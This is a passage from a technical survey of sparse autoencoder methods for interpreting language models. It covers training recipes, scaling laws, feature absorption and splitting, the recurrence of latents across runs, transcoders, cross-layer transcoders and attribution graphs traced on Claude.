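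Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024 introduced **ghost gradients**, a method that works continuously. It replaces the ReLU of dead latents with a function that passes on a training signal even when the pre-activation is negative, and trains these latents to predict what the live ones failed to reconstruct. A month later, Tom Conerly reported in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that a bug had applied ghost gradients to *all* latents at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, which suggests that the method was also helping in some way other than reviving dead latents.

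**An auxiliary loss.** OpenAI's method is similar but simpler. If e = x − x̂ is the SAE's error, the training loss gains the term

(1/32) × ‖e − ê‖²

Here ê is a reconstruction of e from dead latents only, typically the 512 with the largest pre-activations. A latent counts as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. The extra term adds about 10% to training compute. Together with the copied encoder, it kept dead latents to 7% in the SAE with 16 million latents.

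In April 2024, Anthropic reported that an improved training recipe left fewer than 1% of latents dead, by the same 10-million standard, without resampling or ghost gradients. The team had not tested each change separately, so it is unclear which ones were responsible. It had used the recipe on SAEs with up to a few million latents. Gao and colleagues point out that a 34-million-latent SAE Anthropic published the next month had only 12 million live latents. A low share of dead latents in moderately sized SAEs may therefore not carry over to very large ones.

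By Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2025, the team had switched to JumpReLU and was again using an explicit remedy for dead latents. They added a small penalty that pulls the pre-activations of inactive latents up towards the threshold, and found it extremely helpful. They also set the initial encoder biases so that each of the m latents fires on a fraction 10,000/m of activations. About 10,000 latents are therefore active at a time initially, and a sparsity penalty that grows throughout training reduces this number.

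The share of dead latents can be misleading. Bricken and colleagues found a large group of latents that fired on only about one token in 10 million and almost never had a clear meaning. In his replication, Neel Nanda found no dead latents, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction.

### Starting from real activations

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2025 replaced random decoder directions with noisy copies of real activations. The method picks one random activation x for each latent, subtracts the mean μ of the chosen activations, and mixes in a random vector r:

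w = s(x − μ) + (1 − s)r

The vector w becomes both the encoder row and the decoder column. With s = 0.8, L0 was about 17% lower and squared error about 4% lower for an SAE with 524,000 latents trained on a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that had only been pretrained. The gains were smaller for a crosscoder, a related kind of dictionary that covers several layers. Peigné had already proposed initialising from data points, and resampling had done something similar for dead latents.

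Korznikov and colleagues observed that an SAE's loss levels off early in training, while its decoder columns are still close to their starting directions. This could explain why better initialisation helps. It also means that much of a finished dictionary's content may depend on those starting directions.

### How error falls with compute, width and sparsity

Researchers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to many smaller training runs, to plan expensive ones. For SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted this relation between error and compute:

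FVU = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. Ten times as much compute removes about 18% of the error above 0.09. According to the fit, no amount of compute would remove the 0.09 itself, perhaps because activations contain noise or other structure that an SAE can't capture.

They also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving and fitted a formula for the number of latents n and the number of active latents k:

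FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 16,384 latents and k = 32, the formula gives an FVU of about 0.51. Making the dictionary eight times as wide lowers the FVU to 0.42, quadrupling k lowers it to 0.43, and doing both lowers it to 0.34. The formula's second term doesn't depend on width and contributes 0.20 at k = 32. The formula applies only when k is well below the number of dimensions in the activation.

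Wider SAEs also need more data. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so a dictionary ten times as wide needed about 4.5 times as many tokens. The highest workable learning rate fell as 1/√n. Language models with more pretraining compute needed wider SAEs to reach the same error.

These laws predict reconstruction error, which is only a proxy metric. Gao and colleagues called it "arguably unprincipled" to choose a width by minimising error for a given amount of compute, because researchers want the latents themselves and a wider dictionary makes low error easier to achieve. Anthropic also warned that an SAE's loss is an imperfect guide to how useful its latents are, and that the link may break down at large scale.

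### The choice of L0

Papers on new SAE designs usually plot error against L0 and treat any reasonably low L0 as acceptable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns latents that mix features.

The first experiment used artificial data with five features at right angles, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved the SAE away from the correct solution even when it started there. The latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the correlated feature, or a negative component when the correlation was negative.

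A simpler case from their proof shows why. Suppose only one latent may fire at a time. Feature f₁ occurs alone 40% of the time and together with f₂ another 40%, and neither occurs in the remaining 20%. Each feature has strength 1. A latent that points exactly along f₁ has a squared error of 0 when f₁ is alone and 1 when both are present, for an average of 0.4. A latent that points along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂ has errors of 0.308 and 0.077, for an average of 0.154. The mixed latent has a lower average error because it captures part of f₂, which no other latent is available to represent.

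In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, an L0 of 5 corrupted every latent, while an L0 of 18 left many correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a lower squared error (2.73) than an SAE built from the true features (4.88). Comparing designs by their error at a fixed low L0 could therefore favour the wrong dictionary. Lowering L0 gradually from 20 to 11 during training recovered the true features, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not. This supports recipes, such as Anthropic's, that begin with many active latents.

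For real models, where nobody knows the true L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how much the decoder columns overlap:

overlap = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

Mixing the same feature into many latents increases the overlap between their columns, so this overlap should rise when L0 is wrong. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect labelled concepts from a few latents, also worked best near that L0. Most of the public SAEs checked had an L0 below 100.

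This is good evidence that many SAEs are too sparse, but it doesn't identify one correct L0. On one layer of Gemma, the overlap was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. They also suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others in the same SAE.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (September 2026) found that raising L0 can lower sensitivity, which is how often a latent active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with three widths and three values of k. For latents that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.497 at k = 128, while width made little difference. Reconstruction improved over the same range.

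Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to crowding at the TopK cut-off. The scores of the last latent selected and the first one rejected were within 0.01 on 10% of inputs at k = 32, but on 54% at k = 128. When the scores are this close, a slight change in wording can swap one latent for another. Active latents closest to the cut-off dropped out on 94% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Adding a loss term that keeps active latents ranked above their close competitors raised sensitivity by 8.8 percentage points.

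The study doesn't show that k = 32 is better overall. Raising k makes latents fire more often, so the group that fires on 0.5% to 5% of inputs contains different latents at each k. Sensitivity was also higher in SAEs trained on only 200,000 tokens than in those trained on 10 million, so high sensitivity alone isn't a sign of a good dictionary.

Gao and colleagues found that the best k depends on the test. With a larger k, simple text patterns described the latents less well, but removing a latent affected fewer of the model's output predictions. The second trend reversed at k = 512, as k approached the number of dimensions in GPT-2's activations (768).

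### Which settings groups share

The table compares recipes published in 2025 and 2026. Some of the agreement between them comes from copying. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took several JumpReLU constants from Anthropic's January 2025 note, in which the team offered them as a starting point and said it had not extensively tested every choice.

| Setting | Recent recipes | Shared? |
|---|---|---|
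| Optimiser | Adam (Anthropic, Gao and colleagues) or its variant AdamW (Korznikov and colleagues) | Yes |
| Encoder at the start | Copy of the decoder, sometimes rescaled (Anthropic, Gao and colleagues) | Yes |
| Remedy for dead latents | Auxiliary loss for TopK and BatchTopK; penalty on silent latents for JumpReLU | Mostly, for a given sparsity rule |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 to 0.0003 in most recipes; lower for wider SAEs in Gao and colleagues | Mostly |
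| Decoder directions at the start | Random (Gao and colleagues) or noisy copies of activations (Anthropic) | No |
| Decoder column lengths | Fixed at one (Gao and colleagues) or free (Anthropic) | No |
| Learning-rate decay | Over the last 20% of training (Anthropic) or none (Gao and colleagues, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) | No |
| Sparsity warm-up for JumpReLU | Whole run (Anthropic) or first 100 million tokens (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) | No |
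| Training tokens | From 500 million (Korznikov and colleagues) to 40 billion (Gao and colleagues) | No |
| L0 | 80 to 320 (Korznikov and colleagues); 200 to 250 advised for one layer of Gemma-2-2B (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) | No |

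## Dictionary size, feature splitting and whether features recur between runs

A wider dictionary usually reconstructs activations better, but as well as adding new latents, it changes some of those found in a narrower one. Some split into several latents, and others no longer fire on some of the inputs they would be expected to fire on. Even at a fixed width, training again with a different random seed produces a partly different set of latents. If a language model has a definite list of features and SAEs find them, most latents should recur across widths and seeds.

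### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a wider SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate latents for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and tokens starting with an uppercase "L" in an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. This kind of splitting does little harm, because an analyst can easily find both latents.

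Feature absorption is a worse problem. A latent seems to represent a general feature but doesn't activate on some inputs that have it, because a more specific latent has taken over its role. Training for sparsity encourages this. For example, suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and "snake" by a direction n, where s and n are orthogonal unit vectors. The activation is then s + n for "snake" and s for other words starting with S.

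An analyst would want the decoder columns to be s and n, but training can instead produce s and (s + n)/√2, so that the second latent reconstructs "snake" by itself.

| | Columns s and n | Columns s and (s + n)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code for other S-words | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for "snake" | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Active latents on "snake" | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty on "snake" | 2λ | 1.41λ |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |

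An ordinary encoder can produce the second set of codes. If the first latent's encoder row is s − n, its pre-activation is 1 on other S-words and 0 on "snake". These codes reduce the sparsity penalty without adding reconstruction error only because "snake" always starts with S. If n could also occur alone, the second dictionary would have to subtract s to rebuild it, and code values can't be negative. TopK has no sparsity penalty to reduce, but absorption frees one of the k places for another latent, which can lower the error.

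Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents learned each one correctly. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still learned the other two correctly.

Their main example from a real model is a Gemma Scope latent that fires on tokens starting with "S" but not on "short". A second latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder column has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction learned by a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations). But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly as the main one normally does, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero badly damaged the model's ability to name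 the word's first letter, but had little effect when the team first removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder column.

To measure absorption across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues used the same spelling task for all 26 letters:

1. They trained a probe for each letter and found the latent, or group of split latents, that best detected the letter.
2. They collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all of these latents were silent.
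3. They measured how much each remaining latent contributed to the model's spelling of the token.
4. They counted an absorption if one latent contributed far more than any other and its column pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction.

The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly identified as starting with the letter. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs on two other small models, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The rate probably underestimates absorption, since it misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed feature. Karvonen and colleagues later extended the measure to cover both. Absorption matters most to someone using a latent to detect something, such as deceptive behaviour, because the latent can look reliable on typical examples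 and still miss arbitrary cases.

Narrow dictionaries have a different problem, called feature hedging. When there are too few latents for every feature to have its own, training can reduce reconstruction error by mixing part of a feature that has no latent into the latent of a feature it often occurs with. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, the latent along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂ arose because only one latent could fire at a time, but a dictionary with only one latent would give the same result. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but can increase absorption.

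### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to get general and specific latents into the same dictionary. They named the design after Russian nesting dolls. It orders the latents and requires several prefixes of the list to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss is

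loss = sum over the chosen sizes m of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

plus the usual small term for dead latents. In the main experiment, the prefixes contained 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents count towards all five errors, so they do best by covering common, general features. The last group counts towards only one and can specialise.

The snake example shows why this discourages absorption. If the first prefix contains only the "starts with S" latent and the second contains both latents, the columns s and n give an error on "snake" of 1 in the first prefix, where n is missing, and 0 in the second. With the absorbed columns, no latent in the first prefix is active, so its error rises to 2. Absorption now adds 1 to the loss whenever "snake" appears.

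Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, using the BatchTopK rule, and compared them with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary one, and needed one latent per first letter on average instead of three. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the ordinary one, and took about 50% longer to train. The language model's prediction loss was similar for both at higher L0s, so the lost variance may have little effect on the model's predictions.

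They also tested SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories. A standard SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the female-words latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a general female-words latent that still fired on "Lily", alongside specific latents for the names.

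This is strong evidence that the training objective causes much of the absorption in standard SAEs, consistent with the sparsity argument. But the smallest prefix is a narrow dictionary, and hedging is most likely in narrow dictionaries, so a low absorption rate doesn't guarantee that the general latents are pure. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested design does not ensure that the same latents recur between training runs.

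### Stitching dictionaries together and taking latents apart

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any width gives the right dictionary. They called a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't break down into simpler ones). They tested completeness and atomicity on eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and on two from Gemma Scope.

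The first test, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. On GPT-2, a latent from the larger SAE counted as novel if its decoder column had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every decoder column in the smaller SAE. Adding novel latents generally improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Adding the other latents generally made the reconstruction worse because the stitched SAE then represented the same thing twice, so these latents had to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE.

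Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE's squared error was 3.29 when this latent was active and 2.70 when it wasn't. That gap was twice as large as the second-smallest SAE's.

For the second test, the team trained another SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder columns of a large SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each column. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width.

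Training for sparsity can favour latents that represent combinations of features, even when the features are independent. For example, representing three colours and three shapes separately takes six latents, two of which fire for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can give each colour-shape pair its own latent, so only one has to fire.

Leask and colleagues concluded that no single width gives a complete dictionary of atomic features, and advised researchers to choose a width that suits the task. The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that large ones aren't atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder columns, and related concepts may have overlapping directions even if the model treats each as a unit. Absorption would also add a component like "starts with a capital E" to an Einstein latent, so some of the compound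 latents may be products of the training objective that a better objective could avoid.

### Changing the seed or the amount of data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the width fixed and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. To compare two SAEs, they used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

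Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained from different seeds on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose therefore see an SAE as one useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

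Whether latents recur also depends on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's test rose from 2% to 17% and then 29%. For L1 SAEs, it rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million activations, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents have settled.

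These figures may overstate how often features recur between runs. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights. If they did, different seeds would probably have given fewer matches.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such variation is compatible with a fixed set of true features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K feature directions, each multiplied by a positive strength, and that no small group of directions is nearly redundant. If the features also occur in enough different combinations, the true dictionary is essentially unique. No other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K active features,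 and a dictionary with fewer total features would need at least 2K active features for some activations.

Real SAEs are probably much narrower than the true dictionary. The theory's main result, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features outside the m most common. An SAE with m latents and the right sparsity will recover feature i if

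pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant. Widening the dictionary lowers T(m), so more features pass the test, and those that passed before still do.

Peng and colleagues explain the idea with a person who has a limited vocabulary and sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for "sidewalk-tree" would be efficient until the person had to describe a tree by itself. Separate words for "sidewalk" and "tree" are more useful overall, and they remain useful as the vocabulary grows.

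The guarantee is weak. If the share of inputs containing a feature is inversely proportional to the square of its frequency rank, the number of features certain to be recovered grows only as the square root of the dictionary's width. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the guarantee covers.

The experiments used TopK SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of decoder directions at a width of 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

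A third prediction concerns splitting. The theory implies that a general latent lost as the dictionary widens should return once there is room for it and its special cases. Consider the features "pet", "dog" and "cat", where every pet is a dog or a cat:

- With one latent, the SAE learns "pet" with a little of "dog" and "cat" mixed in, which is hedging.
- With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent fires on all pets.
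- With three, it can learn each feature separately.

Words starting with "a" followed this pattern in one of the embedding models. At a width of 512, a single latent fired on 96% of words starting with "ab". At 2,048, the general "a" latent fired on only 24% of them, because a separate "ab" latent fired instead. At 131,072, it fired on 95%.

This is compatible with the snake example, in which absorption saves an active latent even when there is room for every feature. The theory allows as many active latents as there are features present, so saving one brings little benefit. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower SAEs as many active latents as the widest ones, the dip disappeared. They concluded that overly strict sparsity may be the main cause of splitting.

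This suggests another possible explanation for Leask and colleagues' results. L0 in their GPT-2 SAEs stayed between 35 and 44 while the width grew 128-fold, whereas Peng and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries widened. The larger GPT-2 SAEs may have learned compound latents because too few latents could be active at once. Repeating the meta-SAE experiment on wide dictionaries with a much higher L0 would be a good test of this.

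### Why the results seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different widths. Peng and colleagues' figure of 70% is for a fairly small dictionary. They also trained SAEs with different seeds, and at a width of 32,768 their result is fairly close to Paulo and Belrose's.

| Comparison between seeds | Width | Share matched | Approximate number matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, Gemini embeddings | 512 | 92% | 470 |
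| Peng and colleagues, Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 87% | 3,560 |
| Peng and colleagues, Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 54% | 17,860 |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% | 13,800 |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% | 39,300 |

As the Gemini SAEs get wider, the share of latents that are matched falls, but the number of matched latents rises. Paulo and Belrose emphasised the falling share and wrote that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. The theory predicts the rising number. Both descriptions fit the data, but the share matters more to an analyst who picks a latent at random from a wide dictionary.

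**Matching rules** probably explain little of the difference between results. All the comparisons in the table use a threshold of 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same result when they paired each latent with its nearest neighbour instead of using the Hungarian algorithm. However, they also required the encoder directions to match, while Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions. This difference could account for part of the gap between 42% and 54%.

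The choice of model could account for some of it too. A vector that summarises a whole text may have a different structure from an activation for one token, and Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next test. Stability on ordinary language models isn't always low, though. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on GPT-2's residual stream. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs.

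Frequency explains more. The theory predicts that common features are recovered first, and Peng and colleagues found that latents that fire more often were more likely to persist. Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable latents, which recurred in at least 95% of runs, with unstable ones, which recurred in at most 5%. The stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for the unstable ones. Removing the unstable latents also harmed reconstruction less, even when the team removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency.

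Rarity is only part of the explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs point in different directions but occupy largely the same subspace. They reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates an assumption of Peng and colleagues' theory. A model could therefore have many features that SAEs recover reliably and others for which they find only the shared subspace.

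Remedies for splitting can also make latents less stable. The atomic theory recommends more active latents in wider dictionaries, but raising k from 32 to 80 on GPT-2 lowered the share of stable latents from 62% to 50% and doubled the share of unstable ones to 12%. Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend. L1 SAEs were the most stable in both studies, but on GPT-2 they explained less of the variance than TopK SAEs at a similar L0. More training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents in the GPT-2 SAEs were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

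Gerasimov and colleagues improved stability by pooling the latents of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates, and building a new dictionary from the latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The drawback is that a researcher has to train several SAEs to get one.

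## Anthropic's move to cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE trained on the residual stream can show which properties a language model represents at one layer, but not how the model computed them or how later layers use them. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic changed which activations its dictionaries take as input and reconstruct, so that researchers could trace a computation from one latent to the next.

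### SAEs on a commercial model

Most early SAE results came from small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs, with ReLU activations and an L1 penalty, on the residual stream halfway through the model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, of which roughly 2%, 35% and 65% were dead. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance.

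One latent in the widest SAE fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, including those in Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the team fixed this latent at ten times its maximum value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

Another latent responds to errors in code. It fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Setting it to three times its maximum activation on correct code made Claude invent an error message. Setting it to minus five times its maximum on faulty code made Claude predict the output the code would have given without the bug.

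A third latent fires on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that add by calling another function. The team gave Claude a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and set this latent to five times its maximum. Claude answered 3 instead of 2.

These experiments show that the latents can change what Claude writes, though only at strengths far outside the range that ordinary text produces. They don't show how Claude detected that a function performs addition, or how it then produced an answer. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had no rigorous way to check whether their latents captured the model's computations.

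### Transcoders

One way to study an MLP layer's computation is to train SAEs before and after the layer and measure how the earlier latents affect the later ones. But an effect measured on one text may not hold on another, because each latent usually involves many neurons, and each neuron's response depends on everything else it receives. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an early latent for Polish surnames that helps to activate a later latent. A measurement on one text doesn't show whether English surnames would activate the later latent too, or whether Polish surnames always do.

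Their solution was to replace the MLP layer with a sparse one. A transcoder takes the MLP layer's input x and predicts its output y:

c = ReLU(Ex + a)

ŷ = Dc + b

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

The important difference from an SAE is the target, which is y instead of x. Because the transcoder does the work of the MLP layer, an analyst no longer has to follow the original neurons. Suppose latent i at an early layer has the decoder column dᵢ, and latent j at a later layer has the encoder row eⱼ. The direct contribution of the first to the pre-activation of the second is

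cᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The dot product is computed from the trained weights, so it is the same for every text. If it is 0.5, the early latent contributes 1.5 when its value is 3 and nothing when its value is 0.

An analyst can therefore learn something about a latent without looking at text that activates it. Dunefsky and colleagues computed the dot product of one encoder row, from a transcoder on GPT-2 small, with the vector the model assigns to each token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the latent detects European surnames, mainly Polish.

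This would be of little use if transcoder latents were harder to understand than SAE latents. To check, the team mixed 50 random latents from a transcoder on Pythia-410M with 50 from an SAE trained on the same MLP layer's inputs, and judged each one without knowing its source. They found 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable, a difference that could be due to chance. Among these, 16 SAE latents and 6 transcoder latents seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, reported a clearer advantage for transcoders.

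### Crosscoders

Separate dictionaries for each layer represent the same feature many times, because features often stay in the residual stream for many layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which three features would take up 13 latents across a set of SAEs. A model might also spread the computation of one feature over neighbouring layers, and then no single layer's dictionary would capture all of it.

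A crosscoder is one dictionary for several layers. Writing x(1) for the activation at the first layer, and so on up to layer n, it computes a single code for each token and reconstructs every layer from it:

c = ReLU(E(1)x(1) + … + E(n)x(n) + a)

x̂(l) = D(l)c + b(l)

The loss is the squared error summed over all layers, plus an L1 penalty in which each latent's value counts in proportion to the total length of its decoder columns:

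loss = sum over layers of ‖x(l) − x̂(l)‖² + λ × sum over latents of cᵢ(‖dᵢ(1)‖ + … + ‖dᵢ(n)‖)

Each latent has a separate decoder column for each layer, so its direction can change with depth. In an 18-layer research model, the directions did drift, even across layers where the latent remained strong. The crosscoder reached a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. However, each of its latents costs more to train, and at large budgets it needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach a given loss. (Researchers also use crosscoders to compare two models, by treating the models' activations like those of two layers.)

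A latent that reads from every layer can't show which step of a computation came first. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also tried versions in which each latent reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. They warned that the causal account from these versions probably differs from what happens in the model.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, based their method on one of these versions, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Like a transcoder, it predicts the outputs of MLP layers. Like a crosscoder, it lets one latent write to many layers. The latents at layer l read the residual stream there:

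c(l) = JumpReLU(E(l)x(l))

The prediction for that layer's MLP output adds up what the latents of this layer and all earlier layers write to it:

ŷ(l) = D(1→l)c(1) + D(2→l)c(2) + … + D(l→l)c(l)

Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

loss = sum over layers of ‖y(l) − ŷ(l)‖² + λ × sum over latents of tanh(s‖dᵢ‖cᵢ)

Here ‖dᵢ‖ is the norm of latent i's decoder columns joined into one vector, and s is a constant. The tanh function rises quickly from zero and then levels off at one, so the penalty is closer to a count of active latents than L1 is, and it does little to shrink large activations.

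The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an L0 of 88 and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million latents, with an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%.

### From a prompt to an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how active latents influence one another and the model's output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

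1. They replace every MLP layer with the CLT's prediction of its output. The result is called a replacement model.
2. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each earlier token. They also record the numbers by which the model divides activations to normalise their size. They then fix both in the replacement model.
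3. At each layer and token, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which have effects on other nodes but no explained causes.
4. They compute the direct effect of each node on every later one. With attention and normalisation fixed, this is the source latent's value times a weight, as in a transcoder, although the weight now includes paths through attention to other tokens. The effects arriving at a latent add up to its pre-activation.
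5. They prune the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes out of ten.
6. They group similar latents by hand, form a hypothesis about the mechanism, and test it by changing the values of latents in the original model.

Without steps 2 and 3, the replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. The team tested it on text where the original 18-layer model predicts the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's 50% of the time. An error at one layer changes the input to the next, so errors can build up. Adding the error nodes makes the outputs match exactly on the chosen prompt by construction, so the match is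 not evidence that the graph describes the right mechanism.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

One published graph traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" through several parallel paths. On one path, latents for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a latent for that pair of digits, which activates latents for sums ending in 5. Other paths use the approximate size of the numbers to activate latents for a sum near 92. Together, the paths activate a latent for sums ending in 95, and Claude answers 95.

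The latent for the pair of digits is a necessary intermediate step. Suppose a single latent could detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two digits. Its pre-activation would be a contribution from the first digit plus a contribution from the second, so the following would hold:

z(1 + 4) + z(2 + 3) = z(1 + 3) + z(2 + 4)

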